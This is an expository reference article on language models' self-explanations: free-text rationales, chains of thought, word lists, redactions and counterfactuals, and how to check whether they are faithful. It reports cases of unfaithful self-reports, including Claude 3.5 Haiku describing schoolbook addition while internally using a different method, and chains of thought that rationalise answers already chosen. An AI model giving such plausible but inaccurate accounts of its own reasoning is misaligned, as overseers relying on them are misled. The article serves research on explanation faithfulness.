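# Structured and Free-Text Self-Explanations by Language Models, and What Makes an Explanation Checkable

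## Self-explanations and the forms they take

People now ask large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, for judgements as well as facts, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a job applicant suits a post, or whether a patient is likely to fall ill. The model gives a reason for its answer when asked, and often without being asked. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call this reason a self-explanation because the same model produces both the answer and the justification.

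Asking a model to explain its own answers is fairly new. Earlier researchers mostly explained one program with another. They might delete the words of an input one at a time and measure how much each deletion changed the output, or train a second model on explanations written by people and have it comment on the first. Madsen and colleagues criticise the second method because the people who wrote those explanations had no insight into the model being explained. In a self-explanation, the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce both the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle consult or re-enact whatever produced its answer. Models may not actually do this. Madsen and colleagues note that a model that imitates people well enough, both when it answers and when it explains, could write explanations that match its behaviour without consulting anything.

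### Before or after the answer

A model can answer first and explain second, or the other way round. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out both orders in symbols, with $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the answer and $z$ for the explanation. The first order is predict-then-explain:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

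Here the model draws an answer from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, given the input. It then draws an explanation, given the input and that answer. In explain-then-predict the dependence runs the other way:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

In this form, the model writes the explanation first and then reads it together with the input when it answers. The explanation might therefore have helped to produce the answer, which it could not have done if it came afterward.

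The best-known text that a model writes before its answer is the chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps. Researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers and only later came to read it as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, calculates it as 13 cm using Pythagoras' theorem, and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

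The wording of the request is enough to determine which kind of explanation a model gives. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) obtain chains of thought with the instruction "Let's think step by step", and what they call post-hoc explanations by asking the model to justify its earlier answer without changing it.

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer, even though it comes first. A model may favour an answer before it writes the first step, and the steps may then rationalise that answer. Writing the reasoning first allows it to influence the answer but does not guarantee that it does. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) treats the chain of thought as one of several forms of self-explanation, all subject to the same doubts.

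### Faithfulness and plausibility

Those doubts concern two easily confused properties, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out these now-standard definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they complained that much of the research on explaining language models confused the two.

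An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers looked inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table, with a stored pattern for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while other parts of the network calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. That account is plausible but not faithful. If the model had instead described a rough match against stored sums alongside some calculation, its account would have been much more faithful, but most readers would have found it an odd way to arrive at exactly 95. The answer is correct in both cases, so its correctness doesn't help distinguish the two accounts.

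Reading an explanation closely does not show whether it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. People who rate explanations are therefore rating plausibility. The danger is greatest when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful and someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, it may be worse for the judge than having none.

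Perfect faithfulness is an unrealistic standard, because every explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to assess how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a faithful chain of thought need not describe every internal computation, provided it identifies the factors that causally mattered and correctly describes how they fit together. Even this looser standard is hard to apply, because for most answers nobody has examined the network's internal computations the way researchers did when the model added 36 and 59. Sun notes that the usual tests of faithfulness are indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and that they can disagree.

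There is also reason to expect language models to do better at plausibility, because they learn from human writing, much of which consists of people explaining things to each other. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) lists habits that a model could pick up from this writing. People usually name only one or two of many causes, and they add illustrations to help the listener. For example, someone explaining why 12 divided by 4 is 3 may describe sharing a twelve-slice pizza among four friends, even if they didn't use that image to get the answer. This is helpful between people, but in a self-explanation it adds sentences that were never meant to record how the model reached its answer, and a reader can't easily tell which ones they are.

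### Highlights, free text and structure

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks and sorted the explanations into three types by format.

Highlights are words, phrases or sentences from the input that explain the answer. A good highlight is short but sufficient for a reader to reach the answer from the highlighted text alone. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the input's evidence for the answer.

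Free-text explanations are justifications in ordinary prose, which may go beyond the words of the input. An example in the review shows why people want them. The task is to compare two sentences, one in which a white race dog runs on a track and one in which it runs around its owner's yard. The correct label is "contradiction". An annotator can mark the words "track" and "yard", but has to write out the actual reason, that people do not usually have a race track in their yard, because it appears in neither sentence.

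The third type, structured explanations, is harder to define. Wiegreffe and Marasović, who acknowledge that the type has no common definition, describe these explanations as "not entirely free-form although they are still written in natural language". The writer may, for example, have to use particular rules of inference. The datasets they list use different formats. In one, the explanation of a school science answer is a chain of separate facts linked by shared words. In another, annotators must build the explanation from phrases in the question and the passage, joined by a small set of connecting expressions. Two years later, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023), in *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, renamed the type "semi-structured" and repeated that it had no unified definition. They used another format, in which each piece of the explanation consists of two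 concepts and a relation between them, such as "social media; causes; connection". These formats share little beyond having rules that were set before the explanations were written.

People wrote most of these explanations for datasets, to explain why a given input deserves a given label. An annotator who explains the label for the two sentences about the dog is describing the sentences. The explanation can be judged for correctness and clarity but not for faithfulness, because no model has given an answer yet. When a model explains its own answer, the formats are much the same, but the explanation is presented as a description of what the model did.

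The distinction between free text and structure reached self-explanations in two steps. Madsen and colleagues did not use the word "structured". They singled out the self-explanations that a second run of the model can test, by what they call a self-consistency check, and contrasted them with more free-form explanations that resist such testing. Three forms qualified:

- In a counterfactual, the model edits the input so that it would have given a different answer.
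- In a word list, which Madsen and colleagues call feature attribution, the model names the input words that its answer depended on.
- In a redaction, the model blanks those words out and leaves the rest of the input as it was.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three forms and also distinguishes them from free-form explanation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made the link to the older classification explicit in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They call the counterfactual "a structured form of self-explanation" because its writer works under constraints that free text lacks, and they cite Wiegreffe and Marasović for the idea.

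This report borrows its terms a little loosely from Wiegreffe and Marasović's 2021 scheme, which would class a list of input words as a highlight. Edited inputs fall outside the scheme's three types, and Wiegreffe and Marasović mention them separately, in their recommendations for future datasets. For self-explanations, a simpler division into two kinds is more useful. A free-text rationale is a self-explanation in ordinary prose, with no limit on its content or form. A structured explanation is one that the model writes under stated constraints on what it may include and what it must commit to. Word lists, redactions and counterfactuals are structured explanations. A chain of thought is normally free text, even if its steps are numbered, because nothing restricts what a step may contain.

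### One answer, explained four ways

Mayne and colleagues begin with a medical example. A model is given a patient's details: he is a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure (the pressure in the arteries as the heart beats) of 135 millimetres of mercury. The model predicts that he is at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would need to be different for it to predict a low risk, and the model replies that it would have done so if his blood pressure had been 110. The table compares this counterfactual with three invented explanations of the same prediction. The word list and the redaction follow the formats of Madsen and colleagues.

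| Form | What the clinician asks for | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | The reason for the answer | "The patient is 60 and his blood pressure is above the healthy range. Both make heart disease more likely, so his risk is high." |
| Word list | The words without which the model could not give an answer | "60-year-old", "135" |
| Redaction | The same description with those words blanked out | "A REDACTED man with a systolic blood pressure of REDACTED mmHg" |
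| Counterfactual | A changed description that would have led to the answer "low risk" | "A 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 110 mmHg" |

Most clinicians would probably prefer to read the free-text rationale. It is also the explanation that contains the most information about medicine and the least about the model. Everything in it could be true of heart disease even if the model had used only the patient's age and ignored his blood pressure.

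The word list and the redaction amount to nearly the same claim, except that someone else has to find and remove the listed words from the description, whereas in the redaction the model has already removed them. The claim is stronger than it may look, because it means the model could not have given any answer without those words. Neither form shows which way a word counted, so a reader cannot tell from the list alone whether 135 pushed the model towards "high risk" or away from it.

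The counterfactual gives a direction and a number, but it covers only one way of changing the answer. It doesn't rule out that the model would also have predicted a low risk for a man of 40 with the same blood pressure, or for this same man with a blood pressure of 125. Whether a cardiologist would agree that 110 makes the difference matters little here, because the claim is about what this model would answer.

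A model's decision boundary separates inputs that receive one answer from inputs that receive another. If a patient's age and sex stay fixed while his blood pressure falls, the boundary is the point where the model's answer changes from high risk to low. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) write in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that a faithful counterfactual should cross this boundary.

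A fresh context is a new session in which the model sees neither its earlier answer nor its explanation. The clinician has to use one to find out how the model classifies the patient at 110. Madsen and colleagues warn that in the old conversation, the model may switch its answer only because someone has just asked it to.

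## What makes an explanation checkable

The counterfactual supplies an input and the answer the model should give, so the clinician can test it by running the model once more. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines a claim about a model as verifiable if some method that the intended audience accepts as adequate can determine whether the claim accurately describes the model's behaviour. That definition does not exclude free text, but anyone testing free text must first decide what it means, and two careful readers may decide differently.

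Structured explanations avoid much of this difficulty through four constraints. The model must build its explanation only from parts of the input or edits to it, commit to a stated output, and stay within a size limit, and the test must be fixed in advance. Researchers often impose several of these constraints in a single prompt, so it is easy to credit "structure" as a whole rather than individual constraints. The division into four is original to this reference.

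### Content limited to the input

When an explanation consists of parts of the input, or of edits to it, anyone can turn it back into an input and run the model on it. The clinician can blank out "60-year-old" and "135", but she can't turn a remark that high blood pressure makes heart disease more likely into a new input. For this reason, Madsen and colleagues told their models not to explain their answers further. Some models added prose anyway, and the researchers deleted it because their check could not validate it.

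Highlights cannot explain an answer that depends on something missing from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a dataset for detecting personal attacks, where a comment is labelled harmless because it contains no attack. Repetition also makes highlights harder to test. If a film review contains the word "great" twice and the model highlights only one of them, the highlight may be a good justification, but blanking it out leaves the other "great" for the model to use. Researchers can solve this by requiring the model to highlight all the evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović stress that this requirement exists to make faithfulness measurable, and that a highlight can be valid without meeting it.

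### A stated output

An explanation with limited content must also contain a prediction to be checkable. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked models which phrase had most influenced their classification of a text. For a review that ended "Alas, these are only hints", Llama 3 8B named that sentence. That sentence could be the most influential phrase even if the model would still call the review negative without it. The researchers therefore had to supply a prediction. They blanked out the input a fifth at a time, starting with the supposedly important words, and expected the classification to change early if the explanation was faithful.

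Madsen and colleagues ask the model to list the words whose removal should make it answer "unknown," so the request includes a prediction that can be tested. The same list can be a vague remark or a refutable claim, depending on what the model was asked.

A claim that predicts an exact output can fail in more ways than one that predicts only that the output will change. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B a word problem about the weight of a box of sweets. The model correctly answered 16 pounds, and they asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one starting weight from two pounds to three, then answered 26 on the revised problem, where the correct answer was 22. It would have passed if it had claimed only that its answer would no longer be 16.

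The stated output also has to differ from the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Suppose a model misreads a favourable review as negative, and a researcher who goes by the correct label asks for an edit that makes it negative. The model can then pass by returning the review unchanged. Madsen and colleagues noticed this problem and avoided it by discarding every input the model had misclassified. Kalyvas and colleagues instead ask for the opposite of whatever the model predicted.

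### A limit on size

If a model explains its classification of a review by redacting the entire text, the explanation is probably true, since nothing is left to classify. Madsen and colleagues point out that such a redaction would count as faithful but be of little use to people. They set no limit on redactions, and report that they did not see models do this in practice. Listing every word in the review as important would be just as uninformative. A counterfactual has a similar problem when the model replaces a bad review with an entirely different good one.

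In a less extreme case, Mayne and colleagues asked for changes that would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, and OpenAI's model o3 often returned the largest house the task allowed, with the most floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. The edit changes the answer but reveals little about which features mattered. Randl and colleagues argue that the more a counterfactual changes the original case, the less specific it is to that case, until it no longer explains it.

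A limit on an explanation's size makes passing a check stronger evidence for its claim, although the limit itself does not make the claim more likely to be true. The limit can be a fixed number. In Madsen and colleagues' example of a rejected job applicant, the model may change at most five words of the CV, and it changes a biology degree to a computer science degree. Randl and colleagues instead asked for as many phrases as human annotators had marked. Without a limit, size varies widely. On Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' set of yes-or-no decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters, one model's successful edits averaged 14 percent of the length of the text, while another's averaged 61 percent.

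### A test fixed in advance

The clinician could still fool herself. If the model answers "high risk" at 110, she might keep rewording the question until it answers "low risk". *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) guards against this kind of search in experiments on the internal computations of models that explain their answers. The study fixes every measurement, control and decision rule before anyone reads the data that could confirm or refute the claim, and it analyses the final test questions only once. Eftekharizadeh argues that a success is not evidence if researchers dropped one measurement after another until one succeeded.

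When a self-explanation is checked by editing the input, the classification question has to stay the same before and after the edit. Madsen and colleagues used one classification prompt throughout. It mentions redacted words and offers "unknown" as an answer. Counterfactuals need neither, but the researchers kept both to make the runs comparable. If "unknown" were offered only after the redaction, a model might choose it just because it had become an option.

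The second run also needs a fresh context, because the earlier conversation can distort the result substantially in either direction. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested counterfactuals with and without that conversation. On a task of predicting income from census data, Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended answer to 67 percent of its own counterfactuals in a fresh context, and to 99 percent when it could still see the conversation. On the loan and treatment decisions, the figure fell from 90 percent in a fresh context to 77 percent with the conversation visible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, draws the general rule that an explanation must have no influence over its own test.

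Noisy outputs also require a threshold. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the clinician may get "low risk" in six runs out of ten at 110. She should choose a rule for whether that refutes the counterfactual before she sees the results. Longer answers first require a definition of what counts as the same behaviour. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), one model writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether a response contains a particular mistake. Another model applies that question to ten responses from before an edit and ten from after, and the share of yeses in each set gives the two rates. Someone still has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

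If the model answers "high risk" under the agreed test, the counterfactual was wrong. Madsen and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model cannot explain itself, since another prompt or sample might have produced a faithful counterfactual. Eftekharizadeh is even more cautious when a claim concerns a model's internal computation. A failed test then means only that the claim is "not established", because the computation may run through a part of the network that nobody tested.

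### Format and commitment

None of the four constraints concerns layout. Many applications ask a model to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read. A model might reply to the clinician like this:

`{"answer": "high risk", "reason": "His age and blood pressure raise his risk."}`

A program can easily extract a reason from a structured explanation, but the reason is no easier to refute than the same sentence in a paragraph. *VERITYGATE* (2026) proposes a way to check explanations against the data they describe. It similarly points out that tools that force a model to produce valid JSON control the syntax but do not check whether the content is correct.

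Mayne and colleagues also collect their counterfactuals in JSON, with fields for the patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. These counterfactuals are testable because the fields describe a complete patient and the prompt already specifies the answer that patient should receive. JSON makes the numbers easier to find, but an ordinary sentence such as "if his blood pressure were 110, I would have predicted low risk" is just as refutable.

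A prompt can also make an explanation look better without making it more accurate. Kalyvas and colleagues had models identify the main reason for their answer before writing a counterfactual. The resulting edits were smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often.

A structured explanation is testable when its contents determine a definite answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studied checklists and similar structures that models fill in before they answer. In one dataset, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted statements as true or false. The weights determine the grade, so flipping an entry implies exactly one new grade. The researchers edited the structures and asked the models to answer again.

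On a fact-checking dataset, the twelve models' verdicts matched their own checklists about 72 percent of the time on average before the edit, but matched both before and after it only 49 percent of the time. The checklists influenced the verdicts but did not reliably determine them, which a reader could not have learned from the first figure alone. Some of the failures may have been miscalculations, because the gap largely disappeared when the researchers let the models pass the checklist to an external tool that worked out the answer.

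### Six forms and their tests

The table applies the four constraints to the forms of explanation that appear in the rest of this reference, including two that are new here. A minimal counterfactual adds the claim that no smaller edit would have changed the answer. In a yes/no counterfactual claim, someone else proposes an edit and the model predicts whether it would change a particular behaviour.

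| Form | What is claimed | Test that could refute it | What would pass trivially | What is left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | These reasons led to the answer | None until someone derives a prediction from the prose | Reasons vague enough to fit any behaviour | How the model would answer if the facts were different |
| Word list | Without these words, the model could give no answer | Blank out the words and see whether it answers "unknown" | A list of every word | Which way each word counted, and whether all were needed |
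| Redaction | The model could give no answer to this blanked-out text | Run the model on the text as it stands | Blanking out everything | The same as for a word list |
| Counterfactual | This edited input would receive the stated answer | Run the model on the edited input | A complete rewrite, or every value at its extreme | Which of several changes mattered, and what else would have worked |
| Minimal counterfactual | This edit changes the answer and no smaller edit does | Run the edit, then search the smaller ones | A tiny edit to a case already beside the decision boundary | Equally small edits in other directions |
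| Yes/no counterfactual claim | This edit would, or would not, change this behaviour | Run the model with and without the edit and compare | A guess, or always giving the commoner answer | Any cause that the questioner did not think of |

Guessing is a serious problem for the last form, because a single correct "yes" could easily be luck. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* asks for a percentage instead, but 0 percent was the right answer to 1,608 of its 4,520 training questions, so a model that always answered 0 would have been exactly right more than a third of the time. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, make guessing harder by drawing their false claims from edits that an investigating model had picked as promising and tested, so the edits that do nothing look about as plausible as the ones that work.

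### One edit, every smaller edit and "because of his age"

The amount of testing that a claim needs depends on how many cases it covers. Keep the patient's sex fixed, and write $f(a, b)$ for the model's answer at age $a$ and systolic blood pressure $b$. The original answer is $f(60, 135) = \text{high}$. The counterfactual concerns one other case:

$$f(60, 110) = \text{low}$$

One run is enough to check a counterfactual if the model's outputs are stable. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B an income question in fifty wordings and found its predictions stable except in a narrow band around the decision boundary. One run may therefore be enough for an edit that goes well past the boundary, but it is least reliable for a minimal counterfactual, which lies right beside the boundary.

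Suppose the model adds that no smaller change in blood pressure would have been enough. A smaller change is one of less than 25, in either direction, so in whole numbers the claim becomes:

$$f(60, b) = \text{high} \quad \text{for every } b \text{ from } 111 \text{ to } 159$$

That is 48 cases besides the original reading of 135. A single run can refute the claim, for instance if the model predicts a low risk at 125, but the clinician has to run all 48 to confirm it. If she could assume that a lower blood pressure never raises the predicted risk, one run at 111 would be enough, but that assumption is itself a claim about the model.

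The search grows quickly if his age may change too. She would have to run the model on combinations of age and blood pressure, and decide beforehand how many years count as much as one unit of pressure. Mayne and colleagues allowed only 1,936 different patients, so they could run the model on every one. A film review can change in too many ways for a complete search, so Kalyvas and colleagues measure how close an edit stays to the original text and do not claim that it is the smallest edit possible.

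"Because of his age" looks simpler than either of these claims, but it is unclear which cases it covers. It would be a fair description of how any of these three models treats the patient. The first predicts a high risk for everyone aged 55 or over. The second does so only if the person's blood pressure is also at least 120. The third adds age and blood pressure and predicts a high risk if the total is 180 or more. All three predict a high risk for the patient, and all three would predict a low risk if he were 40.

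The models nevertheless make different predictions for other people. If the patient's blood pressure were 110, the first would still predict a high risk and the other two would not. For a man of 40 with a blood pressure of 170, only the third would predict a high risk. Running these two cases is enough to tell the models apart, but the clinician could not have known from the reason which two to run. Even if changing the patient's age to 40 left the prediction the same, someone could still defend the reason by saying that age contributed without being decisive.

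*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in machine translation, where a model's treatment of gender may depend on gender itself or on profession as a proxy for it. Both readings hold up when researchers repeat the original analysis, so they can decide between them only by testing where the readings predict different results on unfamiliar inputs. The clinician can remove the ambiguity by asking the model for a counterfactual, such as "At 40, with the same blood pressure, I would have predicted low risk," and can check it by running the model once on that input.

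### What free text can express

A single edit cannot convey everything important about these models. The counterfactual at 110 is true of both the second and the third. The prose explanation "His age counted only because his blood pressure was at least 120" would distinguish them. It describes an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. To show this with edits, the clinician would need to vary age and blood pressure separately and together, then work out the pattern herself.

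Free text can also draw on background knowledge. Kunz and Kuhlmann report that researchers who study how people use computers often prefer free text because it is naturally understandable. They give the example "He wears shorts because he is in Malta", which works because the listener knows that Malta is warm. Spelling out everything that such a sentence assumes would take a long explanation. But the unstated step makes the explanation harder to test, because the speaker never committed to warmth as the reason.

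Perhaps the strongest argument for prose is that it can state general rules. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes an image classifier that should tell cows from camels but actually tells meadows from deserts. That explanation covers new pictures, and anyone can test it with a picture of a cow in a desert. According to the paper, a good explanation should be open to criticism in this way and also "hard to vary", which roughly means that changing its details would spoil it. "Because of his age" is easy to vary, since it fits three different models unchanged. The rule about meadows and deserts is hard to vary, even though it is ordinary prose.

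Free text can therefore be testable when its content is specific enough. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing explanations of any form by whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, as a faithful explanation should. The observer must still interpret the explanation, so a wrong prediction may be the observer's fault.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which prose and edits work together. Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After an investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The investigator tried other names and concluded that names suggesting a range trigger the error, while neutral names suppress it.

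This explanation came from an outside model, not Gemma, but it shows what a yes/no question would have missed. Someone has to suspect that the names matter before asking Gemma whether changing them would change its answer, while an open-ended explanation can point to a cause the reader hadn't considered. Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of their investigators' explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they judge predictions against the measured results of the edits, never against the explanations themselves.

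## Validity of counterfactuals, word lists and redactions

Chat models often refuse to classify a text when important information is missing, which interfered with earlier tests. Madsen and colleagues describe how Huang and others asked ChatGPT to score its own confidence and the importance of each word. The scores were unreliable, and ChatGPT tended to refuse when information was missing. Madsen's team made use of this tendency by offering "unknown" as an answer.

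### The self-consistency check

The check takes three sessions, each in a fresh context. In one example, Meta's Llama 2 70B (70 billion weights) reads a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film awful and the worst in a long time.

1. The model classifies the review. The prompt warns that the text may contain redacted words and allows four answers: "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". Llama 2 answers "negative".
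2. In a new session, the model receives the review with a request for one form of explanation. For a counterfactual, it must edit the review to make the sentiment positive, with as few edits as possible. For a word list, it must name the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". For a redaction, it must put a marker in place of those words itself.
3. In a third session, the model classifies the changed review under the same prompt as in step 1. A counterfactual passes if the answer is now "positive", and a redaction passes if it is "unknown". A word list also needs the answer "unknown", but a program first has to find the listed words in the review and replace them with the marker.

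The fresh context in step 3 keeps the model from answering "positive" just to comply with the earlier request. If step 2 also starts in a fresh context, the model explains an answer it can't see.

The standard requests do not mention the model's answer. They ask what would make the review positive, which is an ordinary writing exercise. Madsen and colleagues therefore tried versions that asked how "you" or "a human" would classify the text. They thought "you" might matter if models could represent their own behaviour, but it made little difference for Llama 2 70B. Naming the target answer instead of asking for the opposite one also made little difference, except on multiple-choice questions, where several answers could count as the opposite.

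### Results for Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral

The researchers ran the check on five models from 2023: two sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The four tasks were judging film reviews, answering multiple-choice questions about stories (MCTest), working out where someone was in very short artificial stories (bAbI-1), and deciding whether one passage implied another (RTE). Far stronger models have since replaced all five, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest.

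No form of explanation was reliable across the tasks. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals usually passed on film reviews but not on the other tasks, while its word lists did well on bAbI-1 and RTE but not on reviews. Mistral, a tenth of Llama's size, was far better than any other model at listing the words that mattered in a review. Falcon 40B did badly on counterfactuals in every task but had the best redactions for reviews and MCTest. Larger models generally did better, but Falcon was an exception, and its 7B version beat the 40B one at redacting the bAbI-1 stories. That is odd because only two words in those stories, the person and the place, matter to a human reader.

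Comparisons between models are rough because the researchers discarded the inputs each model misclassified, and so evaluated weak and strong classifiers on different sets of texts. RTE had only 277 test items before any exclusions.

Madsen and colleagues consider a failure less informative than a pass. This is true when judging whether a model can explain itself, since one success shows that it can produce a working explanation, while a failure may be due to the wording of the request. But a failure is no less informative about an individual explanation. If Llama 2 still classifies the edited review as negative, that counterfactual is wrong, even if its next one is right. The researchers also regard even one wording that produces unfaithful explanations as a serious problem, because ordinary users will ask once and believe the reply.

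A counterfactual can also pass and explain very little. Llama 2 was asked to make as few edits as possible, but it replaced the Ned Kelly review with a new one that praised a "thrilling" film and recommended it to anyone interested in Australian history. It then classified this review as positive, so the counterfactual passed. When the prompt asked for the opposite sentiment without naming it, the model kept most of the sentences and swapped words. "Awful" became "fantastic" and "worst" became "best", but the model also made the outlaw an Irishman with an Australian accent, when the reviewer had complained of the reverse. This version also passed and is much closer to the original, but a reader still can't tell whether the accent affected the classification.

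### Two words that are each enough

Word lists have a different weakness when a text contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose a review reads "A wonderful cast and a brilliant script", and either adjective is enough for the model to call it positive. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the model's answer, because the other remains. Someone who tested one word at a time would conclude that neither adjective mattered.

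The self-consistency check avoids this mistake if the model lists both words, because the program blanks them out together. Write $x$ for the review, $S$ for the set of listed words and $x \setminus S$ for the review with those words blanked out. The list passes if

$$f(x \setminus S) = \text{unknown}$$

where $f$ is the model's answer. With both adjectives in $S$, the model has nothing to go on and the list passes. But a model that lists only "wonderful" fails, even though that word was enough for the verdict. The failure is fair given the request, which was for words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. It would be a mistake to infer from it that "wonderful" played no part. The case is especially awkward for one-word explanations, which researchers have also used in training.

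A pass leaves something open as well. Compare this model with another that calls the review positive only when it sees both adjectives:

| Adjectives left in the review | Model that needs either one | Model that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" and "brilliant" | positive | positive |
| "wonderful" only | positive | unknown |
| "brilliant" only | positive | unknown |
| neither | unknown | unknown |

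The list "wonderful, brilliant" passes for both models, although they use the words differently. To tell the models apart, someone has to run them again with one adjective blanked out and the other left in. This takes little compute with two words, but ten words have 1,024 possible combinations of blanked and kept words.

The same redundancy affects counterfactuals. If the model changes "wonderful" to "large", the review stays positive and the edit fails. The model has to change both adjectives to succeed, but that edit doesn't show whether it needed one of them or both.

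### The objection to blanked-out text

All these runs use text with missing words, unlike most of what a model processes. The model's answer may therefore reflect how unusual the text is more than the loss of particular words. A cautious model might answer "unknown" whenever the text contains a redaction marker, in which case almost any word list would pass.

Madsen and colleagues reply that deleting words could leave ungrammatical sentences, which would be even stranger than the marker they use instead. Their prompt also explains the marker, and Llama 2 70B classified the original texts about equally well with and without that explanation. This shows that the explanation does no harm, but the original texts contained no markers, so we learn little about how the model handles them.

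Their main reply compares word lists with redactions. The researchers assume that redacted text is normal for the model because the model writes it. Llama 2 70B scored nearly the same on both forms, so they conclude that the markers caused no problems. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a model can write strange text when asked, and any distortion from the markers would affect its answers in both forms.

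The failures are better evidence than the passes, because the models often gave a verdict on text full of markers, so the markers did not automatically produce "unknown". For a model that passes often, a simple control would be to blank out the same number of other words and see whether it can still classify the review.

Another option is to fill the holes with ordinary text. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, examine whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that what it mentions settles the answer whatever the rest of the input contains. They have the model generate the alternative inputs. This avoids markers but requires choosing which range of inputs to consider, and an explanation can be sufficient for one range but not another. For example, "wonderful" may settle the verdict in every review the model would generate, but not in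 a sarcastic review that it wouldn't.

### How often counterfactuals work

A counterfactual needs no markers because the edited text is complete, but it can still fail in two ways. The model may not produce a usable edit, or it may produce one and then not give the intended answer to it. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured the two failures separately for seven models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They used financial tweets, film reviews and pairs of sentences, as well as the income questions, the yes-or-no decisions and the school maths problems. They counted an edit as unusable if, for example, the model returned only a full stop or a much shorter text.

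Six of the seven models nearly always produced an edit. The seventh, Google's Gemma 2 9B, produced usable edits for only 16 percent of the yes-or-no decisions and almost none of the income questions.

Validity varied much more. On the yes-or-no decisions, Gemma 2 27B and both Mistral models gave the intended answer to about 85 percent of their own counterfactuals, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 33 percent. On the income questions, the rates ranged from 6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 100 percent for Gemma 2 27B. According to the paper's text, smaller models tend to do better, but in its figures for these two tasks, the larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. Only the smaller Mistral model did better than its larger version.

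The maths problems, where the answer had to match an exact number, were by far the hardest, with validity in single digits for most models. Validity rose substantially when the model could still see the earlier conversation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues interpret this as a flaw in the models' reasoning, since the conversation should not affect the answer. A simpler explanation may be that the conversation contains the target number, so the model can repeat it without solving the revised problem.

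In tests by Mayne and colleagues on income and house prices, stronger models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave valid counterfactuals more than 99 percent of the time when they could edit as much as they liked, but their rates fell sharply when they had to make the smallest possible edit. Two DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length before answering, reached only 76 to 88 percent even with free editing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100 percent on these income questions, compared with 67 percent on the income questions used by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues. A validity rate therefore depends on the task and prompt as well as the model, and it may not carry over to a similar-sounding task.

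### Trying again until one passes

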